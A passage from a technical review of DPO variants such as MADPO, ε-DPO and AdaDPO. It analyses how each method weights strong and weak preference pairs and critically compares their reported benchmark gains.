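w = σ(c·g) / σ(g) if g > −T, and w = 1 otherwise

and the loss is the DPO loss times this weight:

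loss = −w log σ(βh)

Beta is the same for every pair. Rho accepts Wu and colleagues' premise that narrow preferences need aggressive updates and obvious ones need cautious ones. The weight is supposed to do both by amplifying the signal where c is above 1 and damping it where c is below 1.

### Amplification works mostly by discounting labels

With c at 4, a pair with a gap of +1 gets a weight of σ(4)/σ(1), or 1.34, and a pair with a gap of −1 gets σ(−4)/σ(−1), or 0.07. This "amplification" increases the first pair's gradient by about a third and reduces the second's by 93%, although the gaps are the same size.

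The boost is also limited, because σ(g) is at least one half when the gap is positive. No weight can reach 2, and with c = 4 the largest possible weight is 1.42.

Rho proves that below the threshold, the optimal implicit reward difference is c·g instead of g. The proof averages the loss over labels in both directions, with a share σ(g) of them favouring the better response. For a gap g of 1 and c of 4, the optimal difference rises from 1 to 4. Of that increase, 0.30 (the logarithm of 1.34) comes from extra weight on majority labels and 2.70 from reduced weight on minority labels, whose share of the total weight falls from 27% to under 2%.

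Most datasets label each pair once. For such a pair, the weight only rescales the gradient, so the loss still has no finite optimum. The target of c·g can apply only to groups of similar pairs with labels in both directions. In such a group, MADPO largely replaces the recorded votes with the reward model's ranking. This helps if the minority labels are mistakes, but it overrides them to the same extent if they reflect a real difference in taste.

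### The damping claim

Rho says that for large gaps the method scales the target down by a factor that approaches c_min. The appendix does not prove this. It shows only that, above the threshold, the optimum increases with c, and does not establish by how much.

The size of the effect follows from the expected loss in the same proof. Writing z for βh and taking g to be positive and above T, the loss is

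−σ(c·g) log σ(z) − σ(−g) log σ(−z)

and its minimum is at

z = g + log w

Since w is above one half, the optimum can fall by at most log 2, or 0.69. With a gap of 10 and c = 0.5, w is 0.99 and the optimum moves from 10 to 9.99. Scaling by c would have moved it to 5.

The rule that sets w to 1 for large negative gaps causes the difference. Without it, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 would get a weight of σ(−5)/σ(−10) ≈ 147, and these rare labels would lower the target to 5. Rho adds the rule because such large weights could make training diverge. This is a sound reason, but the rule also removes nearly all of the damping.

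For large positive gaps, both logistic functions approach 1, so the weight does too, unless c_min is exactly zero, in which case the weight approaches one half. Rho instead writes that it converges to a small value.

The next table uses a setting from the first experiments, with c_max = 4, c_min = 0.25, λ = 1 and T = 7.

| Size of gap | c | Weight if the label agrees | Weight if the label disagrees | Optimal βh |
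|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.74 | 1.05 | 0.0003 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 1.01 | 0.0002 | 13.4 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 9.9 |

The optimum does not rise steadily with the gap. A pair with a gap of 5 should end up almost twice as far apart as one with a gap of 7. The column for contradicted labels is odder still, because a label has practically no influence when the reward model contradicts it by 5 but full influence at 7. Rho notes that pairs with very large negative gaps may be mislabelled or adversarial, which is a reason to discount them too.

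Few pairs are likely to reach that region. At a gap of 7, the reward model's predicted probability of a contrary label is about one in a thousand, so most human preference data would lie well below this threshold, where c is close to 4. MADPO then behaves much like DPO with filtered labels and a smaller beta, since a target of 4g at a beta of 0.1 gives the same h as a target of g at 0.025.

### Sentiment with simulated labels

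In the first version of the paper, Rho trained a 270-million-parameter Gemma model to continue negative film reviews with positive text. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, on a scale from −3 to 3. Rho then added random Gumbel noise to the two responses' rewards and chose the one with the higher total as the winner, so the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Rho built three datasets. In the "high quality" dataset, both responses come from the starting model. In the "low quality" dataset, the second response is always a real negative review. The "medium" dataset mixes the two kinds of pair equally. The table gives the average true reward on 2,000 held-out prompts, and the standard errors Rho lists are all 0.05 or less.

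| Dataset | DPO | IPO | β-DPO | MADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1.62 | 0.35 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
| Medium quality | 1.71 | 0.31 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Low quality | 1.48 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 1.95 |

MADPO's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Measured by rho, it is 33% on the high-quality data, although that percentage depends on where the scale puts zero. The classifier's average probability of positive sentiment was 78% with β-DPO and 87% with MADPO.

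The lead is largest where both responses come from the same model. The true gaps between such responses are probably small, and at a gap of 1 the noise produces the wrong label 27% of the time, so a weight that discounts contradicted labels should help most there. Running plain DPO after dropping every pair whose label the reward model contradicts would show how much of the gain comes from cleaner labels.

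Damping could not have contributed much. True gaps on this scale cannot exceed 6, and four of the six MADPO configurations had a threshold of 7 or 10, so with an accurate reward model every pair in those runs fell below the threshold and was amplified. Rho also attributes the gains mainly to amplification, based on an ablation.

The baselines were at a disadvantage. All methods used a beta of 0.1, but Rho tried six configurations of MADPO, five of β-DPO, and only one each of DPO and IPO. At that beta, IPO's target separation is 5 for every pair, while the Bradley–Terry optimum for a gap of 1 is already 10, so IPO's low scores are weak evidence of how a tuned version would perform. The β-DPO search covered scaling factors from 0.4 to 0.8, which suit the published rule. But if the code follows Rho's restatement of that rule, which makes the swings in beta ten times as large, this baseline was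 much less stable than the published method.

### Summaries and inverted labels

The revised version switches to human labels and a larger model. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using the same pairs for the reward model and the policy. Gemini 3 Flash judged the models' summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a model won only if the judge chose its summary both times. The score is the net win rate, which is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

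MADPO outperformed the baselines at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, and Rho again attributes this to the amplification of small gaps. Rho does not claim the method is universally better, because the evidence comes from one model family and one summarisation task.

A separate set of runs compared settings of MADPO against the starting model, with beta at 0.1 and no random sampling. Raising c_max from 2 to 6, with the threshold T at 7, increased the net win rate from about 39% to 58.7%. On 1,000 test posts, the standard error of each figure is at most 3 points, so the trend is real, but it may have a simpler explanation than per-pair adaptation. If most gaps are well below 7, these two settings resemble DPO with betas of about 0.05 and 0.017, and the smaller beta may just suit this task better. Running plain DPO with beta at 0.017 would test this. Changing T had a less regular effect, but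 with c_max at 4 the net win rate stayed above 40% for every T from 3 to 10.

Rho also inverted 30% of the labels and tracked the size of the gradients, which stayed under control. The formula already makes this likely, because no weight can reach 2 and contradicted labels usually get a weight below 1. Gradient size doesn't show whether the model learned the right preferences.

The algebra suggests that MADPO can give inverted labels less weight than correct ones. If a reward model learns from data in which 30% of otherwise unanimous labels are inverted at random, its optimal reward gap is 0.85. With c near 4, a correct label then gets a weight of 1.38 and an inverted one 0.11. This works only if the reward model generalises across pairs. If it memorised the inverted labels, it would give them positive gaps, and MADPO would amplify them.

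A theorem in the MADPO paper bounds how much errors in the reward model's parameters can change the loss. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards and is about 163,000 for rewards between −3 and 3. It also contains a second term that doesn't shrink with more data. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a real training run, though the bounded weights limit the damage from any one pair.

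### How ε-DPO chooses between three betas

Lee and colleagues wanted a beta for each pair without a separate reward model. At every step, ε-DPO considers the current beta and two neighbours:

β⁻ = β / (1 + ε) and β⁺ = β / (1 − ε)

Epsilon-DPO considers two neighbouring betas, which are about 1% below and 1% above the current beta when ε is 0.01, the value that worked best. Ideally, a model would be trained at each beta to see which one separates the preferred response from the rejected one more widely. That would take far too much computation, so epsilon-DPO estimates the two neighbouring models from probabilities that DPO already computes.

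The estimate relies on the known solution of the RLHF objective. Lowering beta by a factor of 1 + ε raises the tilt away from the reference model, π*/π_ref, to the power 1 + ε. Lee and colleagues apply this to each token, following earlier work by Liu and colleagues. A model's logits are the numbers that it converts into next-token probabilities, and the estimates are

logits at β⁻ ≈ (1 + ε) × trained model's logits − ε × reference model's logits

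logits at β⁺ ≈ (1 − ε) × trained model's logits + ε × reference model's logits

The first estimate moves slightly further from the reference model, and the second slightly back towards it. The method then compares the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses under the three models. The pair gets β⁻ if the gap shrinks steadily as beta rises and β⁺ if it grows steadily; otherwise beta stays the same. After the update, the batch's average beta becomes the starting beta for the next step.

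No beta can become negative, because the method only multiplies or divides it by numbers close to 1. The method also adds little computation, since the estimates need no further passes through either model.

### What the test responds to

If the estimate applied to whole responses, the test would depend only on the sign of h. The log-probability gap at β⁻ would be the current gap plus εh, so every pair with a positive h would get the lower beta and every pair with a negative h would get the higher one.

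Working token by token adds a correction. For small ε, the gap changes by roughly

ε [h − (D_w − D_l)]

where D_w is the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' next-token distributions, summed over the preferred response, and D_l is the same sum for the rejected one. Pairs that the model separates well mostly get a lower beta, and pairs that it separates poorly mostly get a higher one. This is the reverse of β-DPO's rule. Lee and colleagues observed the same pattern in models trained on Anthropic's HH data: the pairs that called for a higher beta had smaller implicit reward differences on average. Chai, in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, also raises beta when uncertainty is high, though for whole batches.

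The correction also makes the test sensitive to length. The sums grow with every token, so a preferred answer can get a higher beta just because it is long. One of the HH examples fits this. A user with failing teeth asks for help, the preferred answer is a paragraph of suggestions, and the rejected one is two short sentences with no advice. The model ranks the pair correctly with a difference of 30.4, yet the test raises beta. Under the approximation, that can happen only if D_w exceeds D_l by more than 30.4.

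Two other HH examples support Lee and colleagues' argument that the implicit reward difference is an unreliable guide to quality. In the first, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith. The preferred answer only offers links, while the rejected one tries to tell her life story. The label looks wrong, but the model's reward difference is 88.0. In the second, a user wants a baguette recipe. The preferred answer gives one and the rejected answer mentions a guide without supplying it, but the difference is −43.2.

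They suspect that pair-level β-DPO failed because it relied on this difference and gave little gradient to confusing pairs. The second reason is consistent with the formula, since β-DPO lowers beta for pairs like the baguette one and can even reverse the gradient. The Bessie Smith pair supports it less well. Lee and colleagues say that a higher beta would enlarge the gradient on that pair's bad label, but if 88.0 is h, the gradient is only 0.000015 at a beta of 0.1, and raising beta shrinks it further. Reliance on the implicit difference cannot be the whole explanation either, because the pair-level rule also failed with scores from ArmoRM.

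### A schedule for beta more than a beta for each pair

With ε at 0.01, the highest and lowest betas in one step differ by about 2%. This gives a pair the model separates poorly at most about 2% more gradient than a well-separated one, which on its own can hardly change the outcome of training.

Changes in the shared beta, however, accumulate over training. Suppose that at each step 60% of pairs get β⁻ and 40% get β⁺. The shared beta would then fall by 0.19% a step, reaching about 41% of its starting value after the roughly 470 steps of one pass through UltraFeedback. ε-DPO may therefore work mainly as an automatic schedule that lowers the shared beta. Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made the KL divergence from the reference model rise faster, as a falling beta would.

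They also found that larger values of ε led to more adjustments in both directions. The approximation above doesn't predict this, since it implies that almost every pair is adjusted at any ε. Rounding errors in the model's logits might hide the smallest changes.

Running ordinary DPO with the sequence of shared betas from an ε-DPO run would separate the effect of the changing shared beta from the effect of adjusting beta for each pair. If the result were the same as ε-DPO's, the adjustments to individual pairs would matter only through their average.

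### ε-DPO's results

The main experiments use Meng and colleagues' Instruct setups. The table also includes TR-DPO, which keeps beta fixed and updates the reference model during training. The TR-DPO figures are for the variant that gradually merges the trained model's weights into the reference model.

| Method | Llama 3: length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Mistral: length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
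|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – | – | – | – |
| TR-DPO | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% | – | – | – |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 29.6% | 17.2% |

ε-DPO beats DPO on all six measures, by about 5 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2. It has the highest length-controlled win rate on both models. On Mistral, though, SimPO is about five points ahead on the raw win rate and four on Arena-Hard, and on Llama 3, TR-DPO has the higher raw win rate.

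Lee and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers. For their own method, they searched four learning rates and three values of ε, with the starting beta fixed at 0.01. The gains over DPO are too large to come from picking the best of twelve runs, but differences in software or evaluation between the papers could explain part of them.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on HH at four starting betas and compared win rates with KL divergence. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's, and TR-DPO matched it only at a higher KL divergence. This is the fairer comparison because they ran all the methods themselves, although it uses a small model and PairRM as the judge.

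### AdaDPO's two betas within a pair

*AdaDPO* (May 2026) addresses an imbalance in DPO's gradients between the two responses in a pair. The gradient of DPO's loss with respect to each response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, the gradient on the rejected probability is five times as large. The imbalance grows as training separates the two probabilities, and *AdaDPO* concludes that DPO mostly learns to avoid bad answers.

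Their remedy keeps beta for the rejected response and multiplies it for the preferred one:

β_w = β × (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) / (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The ratio equals e^h. With a stop-gradient on it, the two gradients have the same size. The ratio becomes very large for long responses, so the experiments use per-token averages and cap it at 2. With 200 tokens in each response, an h of 20 makes β_w about 10% larger than β. If the model ranks the pair wrongly by the same amount, β_w is about 10% smaller, so the method pushes the preferred response up less when the model has most to learn.

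The diagnosed imbalance appears when DPO's gradient is taken with respect to the responses' probabilities rather than their log-probabilities. Training changes the network's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a probability equals that probability times its effect on the log-probability. Multiplying by the probability cancels the imbalance, so DPO already pushes the two log-probabilities equally hard. *AdaDPO* acknowledges this balance and deliberately breaks it in favour of the preferred response. The extra weight might still be useful because DPO can make both responses less likely, and favouring the preferred one might counteract this, a question the paper leaves to future work.

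They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with each method at 16 combinations of learning rate and beta. The best runs compare as follows.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.9% | 8.01 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3% | 46.1% | 41.5% | 8.03 |

The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 have standard errors of about 1.8 points, so none of these differences is clear. The full grid of 16 combinations is more informative. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of them but the higher raw win rate in only 9, and its answers were shorter in 12. This suggests that AdaDPO consistently shortens answers but, at most, slightly increases how often the judge prefers them.

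With a full search over learning rate and beta, the plain DPO baseline reached 46.4%, the same score ε-DPO reached in a very similar setup, although the starting model here scored 2.5 points higher.

### What remains of the warning about pair-level beta

MADPO's weights are always positive and come from a frozen reward model, so it avoids the negative betas and the feedback that Wu and colleagues' pair-level rule allowed. But it doesn't adjust beta. Unlike a weight, beta changes how soon a pair's gradient fades as well as how much the pair counts, so MADPO's results can't show whether a per-pair beta without those problems would help.

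ε-DPO does vary beta by pair, but too little to test the warning. A spread of 2% could hardly cause the distortion that Wu and colleagues attributed to outliers with extreme betas. The shared beta has no floor or ceiling, however, and it depends on a model that it also shapes, so a long run could drift far from the starting value. Lee and colleagues trained for one epoch in their experiments.

The clearest evidence on larger differences comes from AdaDPO's cap. At a beta of 0.01, the length-controlled win rate was 44.2% with a cap of 2, 38.4% with a cap of 5 and 34.9% with a cap of 10. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 could matter only if some ratios exceeded 5, which for two 200-token responses means an h above 320. Ratios that large suggest a feedback loop that Wu and colleagues' rule also allowed, in which a wider separation raises β_w and a higher β_w widens the separation. The parallel is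 loose because AdaDPO changes beta for only one of the two responses, but the result supports keeping any such multiplier small.

A direct test would set beta from frozen external scores, let it range from half to twice its usual value, and compare the result with the best constant beta. It would also need to try both raising and lowering beta on well-separated data, because β-DPO raises it and ε-DPO lowers it.

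## What the methods assume about preference strength, and where they conflict

ODPO gives a larger margin to a pair with one helpful and one abusive answer than to a pair that differs only in phrasing, while MADPO is designed to give the first pair less weight than the second. Both methods use external scores to measure the gap between answers, so they can act in opposite ways on the same information. The table groups the main methods by how they treat strong and weak preferences.

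| Method | Treatment of a strong pair | Measure of strength | What it needs from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Larger margin, so more separation | Gap between external scores | Scores whose differences are meaningful |
| Adaptive preference scaling | Larger scale, so more separation | The model's own reward difference | Labels consistent enough to show which preferences are clear |
| γ-PO | Slightly larger margin | The model's own reward difference | A mostly correct model, with label noise concentrated in close pairs |
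| β-DPO | Larger beta, so less separation | The model's own reward difference, averaged over a batch | Reliable labels on close pairs |
| MADPO | Smaller weight above a threshold | Gap from a separate reward model | A reward model that ranks close pairs correctly |
| IPO and SimPO | Same target as any other pair | None | Pairs of similar strength |

α-DPO also gives well-separated pairs larger margins, and ε-DPO mostly lowers their beta, which allows more separation. AMaPO gives no margin to pairs above the batch average, so it belongs with the methods that hold strong pairs back.

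"More" and "less" here compare strong pairs with weak ones in the same run, not with DPO. For example, if 95% of annotators agree on a pair, the optimal h is 14.7 for Ada-DPO with τ capped at 5 and 29.4 for DPO with a beta of 0.1. Ada-DPO widens the contrast between strong and weak preferences, but it can still separate the responses in a strong pair less than DPO does.

### Three pairs on one scale

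Suppose that, at some point in training, the implicit reward difference βh equals the external reward gap for each of three pairs. Both are 0.2 for a weak preference, 3 for a strong one and −1 for a disputed one, where the model and the external scores both contradict the label. The table shows how strongly each method raises the labelled winner relative to the loser, as a multiple of the base beta. A negative value means that the method lowers the winner relative to the loser.

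| Pair | DPO | ODPO, log offset | Pair-level beta | Adaptive scaling | MADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.2) | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Strong (3) | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| Disputed (−1) | 0.73 | undefined | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0.051 |

(The settings are those of earlier examples: α = 0.6 and M₀ = 1 for pair-level beta; ρ = −0.4 and τ between 0.1 and 5 for adaptive scaling, applied here to βh; and c_max = 4, c_min = 0.25, λ = 1 and T = 7 for MADPO.)

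DPO gives the disputed pair the largest gradient and the strong pair the smallest, because the gradient depends only on how far training has already separated the responses in each pair. The weak pair's gradient is 9.5 times the strong pair's.

ODPO almost removes that difference. Its offset multiplies the strong pair's gradient by 2.7 and cuts the weak pair's by about two-thirds. The offset is undefined for the disputed pair, because a negative gap has no logarithm. Amini and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiments because they derived the labels from the scores. A developer whose labels and scores come from different sources would have to drop such pairs, relabel them or choose another function. Using the gap itself as the offset gives the disputed pair a gradient factor of 0.5.

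Pair-level beta does the opposite, giving the weak pair about 80 times the gradient of the strong one. Both pairs get less gradient than under DPO, but the strong pair gets almost none. The disputed pair has a negative beta, so training reverses its label. The published batch-level version would give all three pairs the same beta if they were in the same batch.

Adaptive scaling gives the weak and strong pairs the same gradient at this point, because the gradient is constant over a wide range of correctly ranked pairs. The disputed pair gets a gradient about six times as large.

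MADPO reduces the disputed pair's gradient from the largest to nearly the same as the strong pair's, because the reward model contradicts the disputed pair's label. The strong pair gets 5% more gradient than under DPO because its gap of 3 is below MADPO's threshold of 7. Lowering the threshold to 2 would make it a strong pair by MADPO's definition, but would reduce its weight only to 0.89.

The methods that rely on external scores conflict most clearly at the first training step, when βh is zero for every pair. At that step, DPO, pair-level beta and adaptive scaling treat the three pairs alike. ODPO gives the strong pair a factor of 0.75 and the weak pair 0.17, while MADPO gives the strong pair 0.53 and the weak pair 0.63.

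### The case for separating strong pairs further

The RLHF objective supports giving stronger preferences more separation, because its optimal h is the reward gap divided by beta. A pair with a reward gap of 3 should therefore have 15 times the separation of a pair with a gap of 0.2, but a single binary label doesn't show which gap a pair has. Amini and colleagues similarly criticize supervised fine-tuning for not distinguishing a major error in a summary, such as an invented fact, from a minor one, such as a poorly chosen synonym.

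This argument assumes that score gaps are proportional to differences in quality, so that a gap of 2 represents twice the difference of a gap of 1. Otherwise, an offset based on the gap will distort the strength of the preferences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) requires annotators only to judge which of two preferences is stronger, not to put a number on either. Its loss uses the weaker pair's current reward difference as the margin for the stronger pair.

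Close pairs may also have less reliable labels, an argument that γ-PO relies on. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites evidence from 2022 that the accuracy of preference models roughly follows the logistic function of the reward gap. If so, the label favours the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 3 but only 55% at a gap of 0.2. Small gaps matter in practice because *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* shows that most UltraFeedback pairs have a reward difference near zero under a Mistral model trained with SimPO.

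### The case for learning more from close pairs

Wu et al. and Rho both start from the opposing view, that a model learns an obvious preference quickly and gains little from further training on it. DPO nevertheless keeps pushing the two responses in such a pair apart long after the model ranks them correctly.

Statistics partly supports this view. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the precision that one label adds to an estimate of the reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that annotators prefer the better response. One label therefore adds about 5.5 times as much precision at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 3. But at a gap of 0.2, it takes roughly 270 independent labels for a majority vote to identify the better response 95% of the time, while at a gap of 3 one label is enough. Close pairs are therefore more useful than strong pairs for estimating the size of a gap,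 but less useful for learning which response is better.

The argument for close pairs therefore requires reliable labels or many similar pairs. MADPO instead uses a reward model to determine which labels to discount, and one of Rho's experiments suggests that this model was overconfident. In a stress test, Rho inverted 30% of the training labels, all from pairs with gaps above 7, so at least 30% of the training pairs must have had such gaps. A gap of 7 implies 99.9% agreement, but human raters of summaries agree far less often. The model was probably overconfident because Rho trained it on the same pairs that it then scored.

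Rho also tested the two halves of the method separately on Reddit summaries. Amplification alone had a net win rate of 80.0% to 83.0% against the starting model, depending on the sampling temperature, compared with 48.3% to 52.4% for damping alone and 42.0% to 44.9% for DPO. If the threshold was 7, as in the stress test, amplification applied to fairly strong preferences as well as close ones, so the result shows that larger targets helped on most pairs, not that close pairs deserve priority.

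In a direct comparison without random sampling, the full method beat amplification alone by a net 5.2 points. At higher sampling temperatures, the two were about even. The standard error on 1,000 posts is up to about 3 points, so this is weak evidence that damping strong pairs helps.

### Studies that train on large or small gaps

Several groups have tested the question more directly by training on pairs selected by the size of the gap between the two responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They sampled 5,000 pairs from each group and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap shrank, and the model was also less accurate at ranking the close pairs.

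*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum score gap from one to five, which cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. Because the numbers of pairs were not equal, the larger gap also meant less training, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the gap.

The pattern extends to image generators. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled four images per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and applied DPO to the pair with the largest gap, the pair with the smallest gap, or all six pairs. The largest-gap pairs gave the fastest improvement and the best final result, the smallest-gap pairs did worst, and using all six fell in between. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) supports this with a proof that DPO converges faster on pairs with a large gap in both reward and policy probability,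 though faster convergence doesn't guarantee better answers to new prompts.

In the most systematic study, *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. From each set they took seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest the mean and one and two standard deviations above and below it. They then trained four starting models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 models.

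Pairs with small score gaps did poorly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.63% when trained on responses two and one standard deviations above the mean, compared with 48.18% for responses two standard deviations above and below it. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest widened the gap further but reduced the win rate by about 3 points. That pairing also had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may also be unusual failures that are of little use for correcting the model's typical mistakes.

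These pairings differed in the quality of their responses as well as in the gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, a response one standard deviation above the mean is better than about 84% of the samples, and using it as the rejected response trains the model to avoid good text. Xiao and colleagues' grid includes pairings with equal gaps at different levels of quality, such as +2 against 0 and 0 against −2, which allow a cleaner test of the gap. Their advice that the preferred response should be at least two standard deviations above the mean suggests that quality matters apart from the gap.

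Pang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They found that close pairs helped when the model trained only on the preferred response, with an ordinary supervised loss. If both responses are good, this avoids training the model to make one of them less likely.

### A direct contradiction over hard pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained DPO models on random halves of a dataset and measured each pair's difficulty by its loss when held out. This loss falls as the difference between the model's own implicit rewards rises, so the hardest pairs are those with negative differences, followed by those with small positive ones. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback gave better results than training on all of it. Including the hard pairs consistently lowered performance across four models and two datasets, reducing the win rate by 9.4%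 on UltraFeedback.

Gao and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, because performance did not recover when they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. But this test can't rule out label noise. If 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, ranked pairs by nearly the same quantity but kept the end of the ranking that Gao and colleagues discarded. They calculated implicit reward differences with an existing Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

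| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random sample on all four datasets, but only by about 1 point, and each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. Beating the full dataset is weaker evidence for close pairs, because the random sample also beat it on Skywork. The evidence from reward models is stronger. Selection improved RewardBench accuracy over a random sample by 1.3 to 4.0 points, though training on all pairs did better than selection on three of the four datasets.

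Their theoretical argument has two gaps. First, they say that pairs with small differences produce larger gradients, but they measure those differences with a separate model. At the new model's first step, every pair has the same gradient factor. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* makes this point about external scores. Second, they note that the predicted preference is most uncertain at a difference of zero, but uncertainty can come from a label close to a coin toss as well as from something the model has yet to learn.

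The analysis also assumes that differences are positive, but the ranking puts the most negative ones first. If the existing model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, the selected subset contains only pairs whose labels it contradicts. In that case, it is surprising that a reward model learned more from these pairs than from a random sample. The subset may include many pairs that were labeled correctly but that the existing model had got wrong.

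Part of the contradiction could come from using different models to judge which pairs are hard. Gao and colleagues' models learned from the other half of the same dataset, so a pair looks hard when its label conflicts with the pattern of the other labels. Qi and colleagues' model had prior preference training, and the pairs that look hard are those that conflict with that training. Such a pair could contain either an error or a useful correction.

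Qi and colleagues include Gao and colleagues' method as a baseline, and at 10% of the data it never beat a random sample on length-controlled win rate. But Qi and colleagues describe the method as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, which differs from the published rule, and Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback rather than a tenth.

### Conditions that could favour either side

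Most of the other findings are compatible because they concern different gaps. In the baguette pair described earlier, the preferred answer is clearly better, but the model ranks it far behind. A rule that favours large external gaps and a rule that favours small implicit differences would probably both select this pair. A model may learn most from pairs whose answers clearly differ in quality but which it still ranks wrongly.

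The source of the rejected responses also matters. In Wu and colleagues' high-gap data, a model could identify the rejected answer from Pythia's style alone. Xiao and colleagues removed that shortcut by sampling both responses from the model they were about to train, and found that large gaps helped up to a point.

Human labels on close pairs can be so noisy that they are little better than chance, which favours giving those pairs less influence. A fixed reward model always gives the same two responses the same label, so even close pairs provide consistent information about its ranking, although that ranking may be wrong. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which sets its margin from the starting model's probabilities, recommends a milder margin for data with small gaps and reliable rankings, and a stronger one for data with large gaps, whereas β-DPO treats large gaps more cautiously.

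Pairs with a large preference gap could be more useful in a short training run, and pairs with a small gap in a long one, even on the same data. Early in a run, both kinds have similar gradients under DPO, so large-gap pairs have the advantage of more reliable labels. Later, the gradients of large-gap pairs are close to zero, and most of what remains to learn is in the small-gap pairs.

Larger models can also use more of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best after training on the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model after training on the easiest 81%. A rule that discards or down-weights hard pairs may therefore need a different cut-off for each model.

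A model can also learn from close pairs when not to separate two responses, provided the data mark those pairs as ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested this on Chinese-to-English translation. DPO models trained only on clear preferences gave tied translations large reward differences in both directions, with a standard deviation of about 9. Adding tied pairs to the training data brought the average difference on held-out ties below 0.4, while the average for clear preferences stayed above 2.3.

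## How well the reported gains hold up across papers

Nearly every method described above beats DPO in the paper that introduced it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which most of these papers start from, most of the leads are between one and six points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's score on that model varies by almost nine points between papers, so the size of a lead depends heavily on which DPO run is the baseline.

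### DPO's score on the same starting model

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) split more than ten DPO variants into their component changes and tested these on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares their DPO scores with those from papers already discussed. "Untrained" is the released chat model before further preference training.

| Source of the DPO score | Untrained, length-controlled | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw |
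|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one epoch | 22.9% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| Deng and colleagues (AMaPO) | 26.0% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| Wu and colleagues (β-DPO) | – | 40.4% | 37.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues, three epochs, retuned | 22.9% | 43.7% | 43.9% |
| *AdaDPO* | 28.5% | 46.4% | 44.5% |
| Sun and colleagues (γ-PO) | 28.2% | 46.8% | 42.7% |

The untrained scores span 5.6 points, even though every paper started from the same public model. This range must come from the evaluation, whether from the sampling settings, the prompt format, or the version of the benchmark software. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* lists the software version among the choices that affect its scores.

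The papers report different gains for DPO even after the starting model's score is subtracted. DPO adds 14.3 points in the AMaPO paper and 18.6 in the γ-PO paper. Part of that difference probably comes from the preference data. In both papers the starting model wrote the responses, but PairRM ranked them for AMaPO and the stronger ArmoRM ranked them for γ-PO. The choice of ranker can matter more than the choice of loss. When Wu and colleagues switched from PairRM to ArmoRM, plain SimPO's score rose from 44.7% to 53.7%.

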